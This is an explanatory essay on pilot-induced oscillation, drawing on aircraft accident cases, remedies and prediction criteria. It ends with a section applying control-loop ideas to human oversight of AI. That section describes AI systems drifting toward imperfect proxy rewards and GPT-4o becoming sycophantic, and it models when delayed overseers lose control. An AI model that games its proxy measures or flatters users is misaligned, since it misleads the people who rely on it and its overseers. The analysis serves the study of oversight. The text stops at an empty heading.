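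One such change was in the feel of the Falcon's controls. The control surfaces were fully powered, so springs supplied the resistance in the column. A device called the Arthur unit stiffened the springs at high speed to stop pilots from moving the elevator too far. During the climb out of Athens, the unit failed and went to its light, low-speed setting, and a "PITCH FEEL" warning came on. The captain disengaged the autopilot, moved the column a little for about ten seconds, and judged the forces to be normal. The investigators calculated that he could not have told from such small forces (up to about the weight of 3.4 kilograms) which way the unit had failed. The procedure warned of light or heavy forces without explaining how to tell them apart. Maintenance records listed eight earlier faults connected with this warning, and the ground engineers had told the crew not to expect any problem.

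The captain also seems to have misread the autopilot. It had probably begun to level off at 15,000 feet when the crew entered a new target of 5,000 feet, which made it cancel the level-off and continue descending. The investigators think the captain noticed the missing level-off and pulled gently on the column to help. The autopilot corrected for his pull as a disturbance by trimming the stabiliser nose-down, and he pulled harder. When the column moved faster than a safety monitor allowed, the active autopilot computer disconnected, and within a fifth of a second the resistance at the column fell by about 10 kilograms of force. The column jumped back and the aircraft pulled 2.5 g. A second computer engaged briefly, but the captain overpowered that one too, and from then on he was flying by hand at 332 knots with light controls.

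The captain's first large pull took the elevator control from −3 to +14 degrees, with a force of about 12 kilograms. With the Arthur unit working, the same force would have reached only 4 degrees. The loop's gain was therefore about three and a half times what it would have been with the unit working, far beyond a gain margin of 1.5. This comparison assumes, as the investigators did, that he would have used the same force in both cases. The mismatch would have been smaller for a pilot who judged inputs by how far the column moved.

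Speed made the problem worse because the force on a tail surface grows roughly with the square of the indicated airspeed. A given elevator movement has about 1.6 times the effect at 332 knots that it has at 260. The aircraft's official list of equipment allowed to be out of order set a maximum of 260 knots with the unit in this condition. British and Canadian flight manuals contained the same limit, but the manual for the Greek aircraft did not. The captain regained control once the speed had dropped below 260 knots, as the explanation from gain would predict. But he also stopped reversing the column and held it steadily back, so the record cannot be used to separate the two effects.

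Unlike Nagoya, this was plainly an oscillation. Each swing lasted 2.4 seconds on average, and the captain generally pushed and pulled in time with the changing loads. Delay must have contributed, as it does in any such loop, but the flight recorder sampled the column only once a second, too seldom to measure the captain's lag in swings this short.

The captain may have pulled on the column out of habit from another aircraft. He had 2,213 hours on the Boeing 737-400 and 270 on the Falcon. Pressure on the column of the 737 switches the autopilot into a mode that follows the pilot's inputs, whereas the Falcon's autopilot resists and then disconnects. The investigators offer this habit and a moment of distraction (he was telling the flight attendant the arrival time) as possible explanations. The cockpit voice recorder was broken, so they could not use it to settle the question.

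Less than four weeks later, the copilot of another Falcon 900B in the United States pulled back to level off at 355 knots without disengaging the autopilot. The aircraft went through four oscillations, with loads between +3.3 and −1.2 g. The accounts of this event report no failure of the feel unit. Overpowering the autopilot therefore seems able to start an oscillation by itself, while the failed unit in Romania probably made the swings larger and helped to keep them going. This comparison is suggestive at most, because the two flights differed in other ways. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Dassault Falcon 900B N523AC, Saturday 9 October 1999*, neither the autopilot manual nor the aircraft manual contained an explicit warning against overriding the autopilot. Artificial feel was still a concern in 2013, when a bulletin from Europe's aviation regulator, EASA's *Pilot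 Training*, referred to the Romanian accident and to the upset of another business jet near Moscow in 2010.

#### An F-35A in Alaska, 2025

An F-35A fighter crashed at Eielson Air Force Base on 28 January 2025 after its software received false information that it was on the ground. The 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash* describes how water in the hydraulic fluid froze and kept the nose gear from retracting properly. The pilot ran several checklists and held a conference call with engineers. During attempts to straighten the nose gear, ice formed inside the main landing gear struts and stopped them from extending fully. All the valid weight-on-wheels sensors then indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The computers switched to the control settings for ground operation while the aircraft was still in the air, and it became uncontrollable,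 so the pilot ejected.

The wing describes a loss of control but does not mention a growing swing, so the case is poor evidence about oscillation. It does show how completely a change of mode can alter an aircraft. If the computers no longer respond to the stick in a way that suits flight, no adjustment of the pilot's gain is likely to help. The pilot and the crew on the ground also had plenty of time to think before the switch, so slow reactions are an even less promising explanation than at Nagoya.

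### What delay leaves unexplained

Delay alone cannot explain any of these four accidents. At Nagoya and Eielson, shorter reaction times seem unlikely to have helped. The YF-22 and the Falcon did oscillate, and an oscillation needs lag somewhere in the loop, but this lag was there before the trouble started. The YF-22 flew its first pass with the same pilot, computers and tail, so a fixed delay cannot account for the oscillation two minutes later. The saturated surfaces added 0.3 seconds of delay, but only after the change in settings and the jolt. Events followed a similar order in the Gripen crash in Stockholm, where an unexpectedly strong response also provoked the large corrections that saturated the surfaces.

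It is less clear how much depends on the pilot's ignorance rather than on the change itself. A Boeing 777 test provides one of the few direct comparisons. After a 777 oscillated on landing in 1994, test pilots tried to hold a chosen pitch angle while rolling along the runway. In the normal control mode, a small oscillation developed and made the task extremely difficult. In a simpler backup mode, the pilot could do it easily and without oscillation. The pilots knew what they were testing, yet the oscillation still developed in the normal mode. The pilots in the YF-22 simulator presumably knew about the vectoring settings as well, and they too lost control of the pitch whenever they were aggressive. If the new response leaves too little margin for the task, knowing about it does not make the loop stable, although it gives the pilot a reason to be gentle.

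The Falcon's certification flights, by contrast, suggest that it matters whether the pilot knows of the change. Test pilots flew the aircraft with the "PITCH FEEL" warning on and found no risk of an oscillation that would not die away, even at speeds above that of the accident. They knew that the controls were light, and the procedure in that condition was to avoid large or rapid movements. The captain in 1999 thought his controls were normal. The certification flights may not have included anything like the sudden release of the column when the autopilot disconnected, so the shock could explain part of the difference. Still, pilots who expected the light controls flew safely with them, at least while nothing startled them into a large correction.

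## Pilot error or design fault, and what the remedies show

The National Research Council attributes most severe pilot-induced oscillations to design faults that mislead the pilot into making the motion worse. Investigators often name pilot error as the cause instead, because the aircraft would normally have stayed stable if the pilot had left it alone, and because long study of the recordings can often reveal stick movements that would have avoided the event. The Council accepts both points but argues that a pilot usually cannot work out the right movements during the event.

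Those who blame the pilot and those who blame the design can agree that either a calmer pilot or a less sensitive aircraft could have prevented the oscillation. They disagree about which should have been different. Evidence on that question comes from how other pilots fare in the same aircraft and from what happens when engineers change only the aircraft.

According to the council, almost every fly-by-wire aircraft up to 1997 had at least one such event during its development. In 1974, for example, the YF-16, the prototype of the F-16 fighter, made an unplanned first flight during a high-speed taxi test. Pilot carelessness is unlikely to explain events in so many programmes. However, the pilots were new to the aircraft, and some of the milder events may have been part of learning to fly it.

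### An A320 at Washington

On 27 April 1995, a Northwest Airlines A320 was approaching Washington National Airport in a wind of 17 knots, gusting to 25. At 140 feet, it began to roll from side to side, about 15 degrees each way. The flight recorder showed that the captain had made 12 large, rapid back-and-forth movements of the sidestick, most of them as far as it would go. After about 12 seconds, below 50 feet, the crew broke off the landing. The rolling continued after they had decided to climb away, and lasted 30 seconds in all. They later landed safely.

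The captain reported that the aircraft had rolled 30 degrees without command. The recorder showed that the control surfaces had worked normally, and US accident investigators concluded that the event was consistent with a pilot-induced oscillation. On this evidence alone, pilot error seems a fair description. The captain thought the roll was twice as large as it was and mistook its source. He also had half a minute to notice what was happening, far longer than the T-38 or Gripen pilots had. This is hard to reconcile with the view that pilots cannot find the right response in time.

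The National Research Council reports about ten earlier incidents involving A320s landing in gusty wind with the flaps at the same intermediate setting. Some of the pilots had trouble controlling roll. Airbus first advised crews to use full flaps in turbulence whenever possible, then developed a software change that made the aircraft less sensitive to sideways movements of the stick. But its service bulletin did not make clear how much the change improved the handling, and neither the French nor the American regulator made it compulsory. Some airlines, especially in Europe, installed the change, but Northwest did not. Its pilots were using the intermediate setting to reduce noise and did not know about the advice on flaps.

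Northwest installed the software on all its A320s after the incident, and it later became mandatory. By the time of the council's 1997 report, operators had reported no further problems. This is moderately good evidence of a design fault, because crews had run into similar trouble in the same configuration and it apparently stopped after the aircraft were modified. But the council does not say how many gusty landings took place before and after the change, and the advice on flaps may also have helped. A gust probably started the rolling, and the captain's full stick movements clearly kept it going, but nobody had told him that the aircraft had a known weakness or that there was a remedy for it.

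### A Boeing 777 that other pilots had landed without trouble

A Boeing 777 oscillated in pitch on 24 July 1994, during the thirty-fifth landing of its test programme. After touchdown, the speedbrakes (panels on the wing that reduce lift) extended automatically, and the aircraft dropped and pitched nose-down. The pilot quickly pulled the column back. The nose rose too far, so he pushed it forward, and the cycle repeated twice more before the other pilot intervened and the nose wheel reached the runway. A similar event occurred later that day.

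Further tests pointed to the control system rather than the pilot, even though none of the first five test pilots had had any difficulty landing the aircraft. In the runway comparison described earlier, an oscillation developed only in the normal control mode. The council identifies an integrator in that mode as the main source of the instability. An integrator adds up the remaining error over time and keeps moving the elevator until the error is gone. This makes control precise in steady flight, but the accumulated correction lags behind the pilot's inputs. On the 777, the integrator made the elevator respond too strongly to slow column movements and added phase lag.

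Boeing cut the integrator's gain from 8 to 3 at touchdown. On the same runway task, a pilot could then bring the nose to 7.5, 6 and 5 degrees in turn with good control. Engineers also removed a delay that had appeared when the pilot reversed a large column movement, adjusted the timing of the speedbrakes, and added a filter to the column's signal. The runway tests are stronger evidence than the A320's later record because pilots repeated the same task before and after a specific change. The remedy's drawback is that the control system now changes at touchdown, which can itself surprise a pilot if engineers do not make the change smooth.

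The earlier pilots' success therefore shows only that they had not met the conditions that exposed the problem. The National Research Council reported that customers' pilots were the first to encounter several of the 777's oscillations, and that Boeing's own pilots could usually reproduce them once they knew about them. The weakness was in the aircraft, though some pilots triggered it more readily than others.

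### Lower gain and less delay

The C-17, a large military transport, had several of the faults described in this report. On 22 June 1993, a test crew was landing one with a hydraulic system switched off. The pilot used the rudder to correct for a crosswind, the wings began to rock, and his attempts to level them produced an oscillation at about 0.5 Hz. When the aircraft was 15 feet above the ground and banked at nearly 10 degrees, the copilot began to move his own stick the opposite way. The aircraft steadied after two more cycles, and the crew went around.

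The ailerons, which control roll, had been moving at their top speed of 37 degrees per second. The council's analysis traces this to high gain, both in the response to the stick and in the automatic system that steadied the aircraft. Engineers reduced the total gain in roll so that the same stick movement commanded less aileron movement. They removed unnecessary filters and adjusted others to reduce phase lag. They also changed how roll control was divided between the ailerons and the spoilers, which are panels on top of the wing. Because the three changes were made together, nobody can say how much each contributed, but all of them were changes to the aircraft.

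Lower gain makes an aircraft feel sluggish and can leave the pilot with too little control in a strong gust. It may also help less than engineers expect, because pilots tend to compensate for a less sensitive aircraft by moving the stick further. They cannot do this once the stick has reached its stop, as it did on most of the A320 captain's movements. On the C-17, lowering the gain also kept the ailerons further from their top speed, which removed a source of lag.

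Reducing delay addresses the problem more directly, but the filters that cause it are often needed to suppress structural vibration. Pilots of the 777 and of the CH-53E, a heavy helicopter, had set off structural vibrations at around 3 Hz. Engineers suppressed the vibrations by filtering the pilots' commands, which added delay at lower frequencies. As manufacturers build lighter and more flexible aircraft, the structures vibrate at lower frequencies, so the filters have to work closer to the frequencies at which pilots steer. The council expects filtering to reach its limits when the added delay spoils the handling.

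To prevent rate limiting, the council prefers control systems that never command a surface to move faster than it can. Failing that, engineers can compensate for some of the lag in software, as Saab did on the Gripen. They can also stop an integrator from accumulating commands after a surface has reached its limit. Otherwise, the surface won't respond when the pilot reverses the stick until the stored command has run down.

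### Filters that respond to the pilot

Another approach changes the aircraft's response only when the pilot starts moving the stick as pilots do in an oscillation. The Shuttle's adaptive stick filter worked this way. Bailey and Smith (1981), in *An In-Flight Investigation of Pilot-Induced Oscillation Suppression Filters*, tested similar filters in the NT-33, a jet trainer whose computers could imitate other aircraft. Three pilots made 40 evaluations, each with at least two real landings that required a swerve to line up with the runway. The pilots did not know which aircraft the computer was imitating or whether a filter was on.

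The imitated aircraft was either a good one or the same one with one of three faults: a delay of 0.09 seconds, a delay of 0.14 seconds, or a smoothing filter that made the nose slow to respond. The table gives every Cooper-Harper rating (lower is better) for the main series of suppression filters.

| Imitated aircraft | No suppression filter | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
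| 0.09 s of added delay | 5, 6 | 5 | 5 | Not flown |
| 0.14 s of added delay | 9, 9 | 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Slow to respond | 7, 7, 8 | 10 | 6, 8, 8 | 8 |

The first column alone supports the delay explanation. An extra 0.14 seconds turned an aircraft that pilots liked into one they could barely control. The strong filter then reversed most of this decline in handling. The safety pilot in the rear seat, who rated each landing independently, saw a smaller improvement, from 8 and 8 to 6 and 7. The filters did little for the slow aircraft, probably because they weakened a response that was already sluggish. Another filter, based on stick speed, did not help in any of its few trials.

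The medium filter was erratic. One pilot flew it twice without knowing it was the same filter, and rated it 5 the first time and 9 the second. It kept changing the aircraft's gain during the landing while the pilot was trying to adapt to the aircraft. The strong filter avoided this because it unexpectedly reached its limit early and stayed there for almost the whole landing, so it hardly adapted.

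A simple reduction in gain would then seem to explain its success, but Bailey and Smith tried that too. They halved the delayed aircraft's response to the stick, and the pilot still rated it 9. The shape of the response suggests a reason. With the stick moved d inches, the computer's command was

(0.35 + 0.134·F·d)·d

where F was 1 without a filter and 0.1 with the strong filter at its limit. When F is 1, a pilot who moves the stick 3 inches instead of 1 gets 55 per cent more response per inch, which is more than a typical gain margin of 1.5 allows. Halving the whole response leaves this increase unchanged. With F at 0.1, the increase is only 7 per cent. The strong filter may therefore have worked because it stopped the loop's gain from rising as the swing grew. A single evaluation by one pilot cannot settle this, but it does suggest that lower gain is a less general cure than the A320 and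 C-17 cases imply.

### Warnings through the stick

Fly-by-wire removed the stick resistance that had once warned pilots of rate limiting, but the National Research Council points out that designers could restore it artificially, with a stick that moves with the surface or resists when the surface falls behind. This would alert the pilot to rate limiting without changing how the aircraft responds. It could also work faster than a warning light or sound, such as the Gripen's, because the pilot would feel it in the hand moving the stick.

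A force cue for rate limiting requires motors and linkages, which add weight and take up space, while cockpit designers have been moving towards small, light sticks. The case for this remedy is weaker than the case for changes that engineers tested in flight, because it rests mainly on the cue's mechanism and on experience with older aircraft, which also oscillated. The cue would also do nothing about an ordinary delay or a sudden change of gain when the control surfaces are keeping up with commands.

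### When a pilot can let go

Letting go of the controls reduces the pilot's gain to zero. It needs no new equipment, and it ended the oscillations of the T-38 and Enterprise. Oscillations that engineers later cured by changing the aircraft had also depended on a pilot's inputs, so the success of letting go does not prove that the pilot was at fault, though it is sometimes taken as proof.

Letting go of the controls works only if the aircraft is stable and has enough time to settle. The C-17's wings span about 170 feet, so a bank of 10 degrees lowers one wingtip by about 15 feet, which was the aircraft's height at the time. A pilot who let go at that height would have had to trust that the bank would not increase before the wheels touched. During refuelling, the tanker is just as close. If the aircraft is badly out of trim, as at Nagoya, it will not return to steady flight by itself. In the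 unstable Gripen, letting go might have helped early on but could not guarantee recovery once the control surfaces had saturated.

The pilot must also recognise the oscillation. The A320 captain believed the aircraft was rolling by itself, and to a pilot who believes that, letting go looks like the worst possible choice. The National Research Council found that airline pilots had little or no experience of these events and no training in recognising the first signs. It recommended better education and a reporting system that would not punish pilots for inadvertent actions. Pilots who expect to be blamed for an oscillation have less reason to report it, so engineers have fewer chances to discover a fault that several pilots have already encountered.

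### How engineers look for the problem

Engineers can estimate an aircraft's susceptibility to pilot-induced oscillation before anyone flies it. In a widely used method, they calculate or measure how far the nose lags behind the stick as the stick moves back and forth at increasing frequencies, and they summarise the result in two numbers.

For a well-behaved aircraft, the bandwidth is the frequency at which the nose lags the stick by 135 degrees. At that frequency, a pilot who adds no lag has a phase margin of 45 degrees. A higher bandwidth lets the pilot correct faster-changing errors without much anticipation.

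The phase delay measures how quickly the lag grows beyond that point. Let ω₁₈₀ be the frequency at which the lag reaches 180 degrees, and let Δ be the additional lag, in degrees, at twice that frequency. Then

phase delay = Δ / (57.3 × 2ω₁₈₀)

with ω₁₈₀ in radians per second and the result in seconds. If the phase delay is large, the aircraft's behaviour deteriorates sharply when a pilot raises the gain slightly.

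The National Research Council treats an aircraft as resistant to oscillation in pitch during landing if its bandwidth is between 1 and 6 rad/s and its phase delay is no more than 0.15 seconds. The limit on phase delay is about 0.19 seconds for tasks such as precise tracking away from the ground. For roll, where there is less evidence, the limit is about 0.17 seconds.

An idealised aircraft that responds to a steady push with a steady pitch rate, after a pure delay of τ seconds, has a bandwidth of π/(4τ) and a phase delay of τ/2. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the bandwidth is 3.9 rad/s and the phase delay is 0.10 seconds, both comfortably within the limits. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the phase delay is exactly 0.15 seconds. The same method, applied to the formula given earlier for Enterprise's pitch response, gives a bandwidth of about 1.5 rad/s and a phase delay of about 0.18 seconds, so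 the criterion would have flagged the orbiter before its fifth flight.

A helicopter experiment shows how a change in these numbers affects a pilot. The pilot had to hover level with a board on a vehicle, which then moved 100 metres sideways in 20 seconds. With the helicopter's own delay of 0.09 seconds, the bandwidth was 2.6 rad/s and the phase delay 0.10 seconds. The pilot rated it 5, with no tendency to oscillate. Engineers then added 0.1 seconds of delay. The bandwidth fell to 2.2 rad/s, the phase delay rose to 0.17 seconds, the rating worsened to 7, and a clear tendency to oscillate appeared. The council warns that delay may not have been the main reason. The stick had very little damping, so the helicopter's motion could move it by shaking the pilot's arm. The added delay evidently made this worse, but the test cannot separate the two effects.

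Engineers need to follow such calculations with tests that use demanding tasks, because gradual testing can miss an abrupt change such as the F-14's. The council suggests flying along a runway at a constant height of about 5 feet, refuelling without touching the edge of the basket, and landing on a spot that moves at the last moment. Saab developed a deliberately crude test called the "klonk" method. The pilot moves the stick to its forward or backward stop, waits for the nose to reach the end of its swing, then moves the stick to the opposite stop, and repeats this perhaps ten times while also commanding roll. Engineers check whether the aircraft stays controllable. In its list of lessons, the council rules out the objection that pilots do not fly like that, which Saab's reviewers had raised before the Stockholm crash.

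Testing also needs a variety of pilots. Suppose one pilot in ten would provoke a certain oscillation during ordinary test landings. Five pilots would all miss it 59 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance of finding it would require 22 pilots. If a harder task provoked the oscillation in half of all pilots, five would all miss it only 3 per cent of the time. This arithmetic assumes a random sample of pilots, but test pilots adapt to a poor aircraft unusually quickly, often without noticing. Airbus therefore tries to include pilots who do not know the aircraft, as well as test pilots who rarely provoke oscillations and others who have experienced many.

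### What the criteria miss

The bandwidth criterion works best for oscillations in which the aircraft responds in proportion to the stick. The X-15 and the YF-12 both oscillated, yet their ordinary responses fall well inside the criterion's safe region. The T-38's response does too, unless engineers add a condition on how far the nose falls back after the pilot releases the stick. These misses are expected, because a measurement made with small, regular stick movements doesn't show whether a control surface saturates or the aircraft's response changes.

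The result can also depend on what engineers count as the pilot's input. In Boeing's tests of the 777 in roll, the phase delay was always below 0.14 seconds when measured from the position of the control wheel, but between 0.2 and 0.34 seconds, well over the limit, when measured from the force on it. Pilots gave the aircraft a rating of 2 in demanding tasks, so position was the better predictor in this case.

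Other criteria flag too many aircraft. The Smith-Geddes criterion estimates the frequency at which a pilot will try to control the aircraft and checks whether the aircraft's response lags the pilot's input by at least 180 degrees at that frequency. In one review of 51 test configurations, it classed 48 as susceptible, but only 17 oscillated. An aircraft that passes is probably safe from this kind of oscillation, but failing is only weak evidence that an aircraft is susceptible. The council recommends using several criteria together.

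*A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Kivioja, Larson and colleagues, 1996) compared predictions with pilots' ratings of ten configurations in landings of a modified F-16. The bandwidth criterion matched the pilots' opinion about half the time. Adding the condition on how far the nose falls back reduced agreement to about 30 per cent. Applying that condition only where it had affected the pilots raised agreement to about 70 per cent, but the testers chose those cases after seeing the results. The study concerned handling in general, so its figures do not directly measure how often the criteria miss oscillations.

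In 1997, the National Research Council found no validated criterion for oscillations that involve rate limiting or a change in the aircraft, and the FAA had no structured criteria for assessing such problems when it certified an aircraft. The 2022 conference paper *A theoretical basis for adverse aircraft-pilot coupling* still finds that no reliable quantitative method can definitively predict how likely these events are. It presents an adaptive model of the pilot and a new measure, Relative Margin Proximity, both developed using a simulator with a motor-driven sidestick. The measure agreed with the severity ratings that pilots had already given to a set of aircraft configurations, which is an easier test than predicting an oscillation in an aircraft that nobody has yet flown.

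## The case that slow overseers can destabilise fast automated processes

Flight experience shows that late, strong corrections can move a system further from what people want. This matters for AI systems, which developers train partly on imperfect stand-ins for what people want, such as users' ratings of answers. A system that learns to score well on these measures may drift away from its purpose. A common reply is that people will notice the drift and keep correcting the measures, but this assumes that each correction brings the system closer to what people want.

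An overseer is a person or team that watches an automated process and corrects it. Even careful overseers can destabilise an AI system that does not resist them, if their delay in responding is long compared with the time in which the process changes. If the system starts to work ten times faster and its overseers still take a week to respond, the delay is ten times as long relative to the process. The overseers would then have to correct more gently to keep the loop stable. But a visible failure brings public anger and commercial losses, which push them towards a large, immediate remedy, much as being close to the runway puts pressure on a pilot.

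Delay can also destabilise systems outside aviation. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) gives the general example of a slow or faulty actuator destabilising a system whose controller was designed for a shorter delay.

### The overseer's loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a control loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene. In its hospital example, a radiologist can override a single AI reading, while a governance committee can restrict the system to certain patients. The radiologist can act on one scan straight away, but the committee looks for patterns that emerge across many patients, so its loop has a much longer delay.

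| Part of the loop | Pilot | Overseer of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What is observed | Pitch, height, forces on the body | Test scores, user ratings, automated flags, complaints |
| Detection and decision | Tenths of a second | Hours to months, including meetings and approvals |
| Repair | An actuator moves a control surface | New instructions, a return to an earlier version, or retraining |
| Gain | Stick movement for an error of a given size | Size of the change to a rule or reward for a fault of a given size |
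| Saturation | A surface moves at top speed and falls behind | Faults arrive faster than staff can deal with them |
| Hidden change | The same stick movement has a new effect | The same repair has a new effect |

Delay continues after the overseers decide what to do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) considers an AI system that monitors chat messages for threats. Changing what the system looks for requires testing, deployment and approval, which all take time. Meanwhile, the people behind the threats change how they communicate, so the fix may target a pattern they have already abandoned.

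Saturation can lengthen the delay further. A team that can review 100 reports a day keeps up if 90 arrive each day. If 150 arrive, the backlog grows by 50 a day, and after ten days a new report has to wait five days. A control surface has a similar limit on how fast it can move. In both cases, the loop works normally until the load exceeds the limit, and then the delay grows with the load.

Gain, the size of a correction relative to the error, is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to organisations. Engineers can measure how many degrees a pilot moves the stick for each degree of pitch error, but a changed instruction and a retrained model have no common unit. The comparison can therefore suggest where an organisation's loop might become unstable, but it can't provide a numerical limit.

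### An error that grows by itself

In the crossover model, an error stays the same size if nobody corrects it. Some errors might grow instead. For example, an AI system that helps to train its successors could pass on a fault that each generation makes worse. A simple equation for such an error is

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

where a is the rate at which the error grows by itself, k is the overseer's gain, and τ is the total delay between an error and the repair that responds to it. The equation is a model, not a measurement of any AI system.

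The gain now has a lower limit as well as an upper one. If k is below a, the correction is too weak to stop the growth. If k is too high, the error oscillates with increasing size. The upper limit can be found as before, by supposing that the error swings steadily at a frequency ω. The equation then requires

tan(ωτ) = ω/a and k = √(a² + ω²)

For angles up to a quarter of a cycle, the tangent of an angle is larger than the angle. So ω/a must be larger than ωτ, which means aτ must be less than 1. As aτ approaches 1, the upper and lower limits on k meet, and beyond that point no k works.

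The table uses a growth rate of 0.1 per day, at which an uncorrected error doubles every seven days.

| Delay | k must exceed (per day) | k must stay below (per day) | Length of one swing at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.10 | 1.51 | 4 days |
| 2 days | 0.10 | 0.72 | 9 days |
| 5 days | 0.10 | 0.25 | 27 days |
| 8 days | 0.10 | 0.14 | 66 days |
| 12 days | No value works | No value works | – |

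With a delay of five days, an overseer who chose a gain of 0.16 could be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. With eight days, even the best choice leaves room for an error of less than 20 per cent. With twelve days, a weak correction lets the error run away in one direction, and a stronger one produces growing swings. Letting go, which saved the T-38, does not help here because the error grows without any correction. (Stopping the process itself is a different remedy.)

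The limit applies to overseers who respond only to the latest error they have observed. Overseers can do better if they predict how large an error will be when a repair takes effect, make a single repair of that size, and then repeat. If the true growth rate is 0.10 per day and the delay is twelve days, the error grows 3.3-fold before each repair takes effect. The errors then shrink from one repair to the next only if the overseers estimate the growth rate at between about 0.07 and 0.12 per day. With a delay of five days, any estimate from zero to 0.19 would work. Prediction therefore removes the absolute limit, but longer delays require the overseers to know the growth rate more accurately. They may have little idea of the rate when the failure is of a new kind.

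### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Financial markets provide records of people trying to correct fast software. Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

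Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Before 1 August, a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Orders with this flag worked correctly on seven servers but activated Power Peg on the eighth. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, so Power Peg kept sending orders indefinitely. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 per second.

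Knight had a chance to catch the fault before trading opened at 9.30. From about 8.01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit or raise an alarm. The fault also caused heavy trading, which made the tool's reports late and inaccurate when Knight needed them to correct the fault.

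Engineers then tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, so further orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. If the eight servers shared the orders equally, this could have made the faulty trading up to eight times as fast. The SEC found that the repair worsened the problem, but did not report when the repair happened or how large its effect was.

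Knight's correction enlarged the error, but the case is a poor example of overshoot caused by delay, because the repair would have done harm even in the first minute and the trading did not oscillate. The case is closer to the YF-22 crash, in which the controls had changed in a way the pilot did not know about. Removing the newest code is a sensible first response to a new fault, but at Knight, removing it changed the flag's effect.

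Delay did make the fault much more expensive, with losses averaging about $10 million per minute. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Over a longer timescale, Knight's corrections were too weak rather than too strong. The SEC found that it had responded too narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

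### OpenAI's corrections to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's changes of tone in 2025 and 2026 look more like an oscillation. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it sycophantic, or overly flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its evaluations and a small trial with users had gone well.

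OpenAI clearly saw the problem by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took around 24 hours. The first remedy came about three days after the release began, and the full one after about five.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default on 7 August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. Users then complained that the new model was cold, or, in the words of OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, "too reserved and professional". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users five days after the switch, made GPT-5 warmer three days later, and made further changes of tone after that.

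| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April 2025 | Update to GPT-4o | More agreeable |
| 27–29 April 2025 | New instructions, then the earlier version | Less agreeable |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default | Less agreeable |
| 12–15 August 2025 | GPT-4o returns, GPT-5 changes | Warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer, more conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant changes | More conversational |
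| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant changes again | More measured |

A sequence like this could come from overseers who overshoot because their information is old, or from overseers whose aims change or conflict.

The 14.5 per cent probably describes the GPT-4o that people were using in August, since OpenAI used that version for its other comparisons. If so, flattery was still a problem when GPT-5 arrived, even though OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update 100 days earlier.

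The August changes did not simply reverse the correction either. According to OpenAI, internal tests found that the warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic than the version it replaced. This suggests that the original correction had reduced warmth, which users valued, along with flattery, and that only the warmth needed restoring. OpenAI had acknowledged at the launch of GPT-5 that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

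The people who objected to GPT-5 may also have wanted something different from those who had objected to flattery. OpenAI (2026) says it brought back GPT-4o because some paying users preferred its warmth and needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. In November and December 2025, it gave users more control over tone, including a setting for warmth. This let different users have different settings, whereas everyone on board an aircraft has to share the same pitch.

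Conflicting aims therefore explain the events of August better than delay does. Even with faster information, OpenAI would not have known how much warmth to give up to reduce flattery. Delay was not the main cause of the April failure either, because the user ratings favoured the wrong behaviour however quickly they arrived.

The changes of January and February 2026 are harder to interpret. OpenAI made the same model "more conversational" and then, 19 days later, "more measured and grounded in tone". This could be a small overshoot, but a model can become both more conversational and more measured, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give no reason for the second change. The notes also contain no results from a single test of tone repeated on every version, which could show whether the model had swung past a target and back.

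OpenAI's delays in making other repairs have varied. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. In January 2026, while reducing GPT-5.2's thinking time, OpenAI accidentally lowered another setting and took 25 days to restore it. In the equation for a self-growing error, proportional correction with a five-day delay works only if the error takes more than about 3.5 days to double. With a 25-day delay, the error must take more than 17 days to double. However, there is no sign that any of these faults grew by themselves, and a released model generally stays the same until its developer changes it.

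### Models of an oversight race

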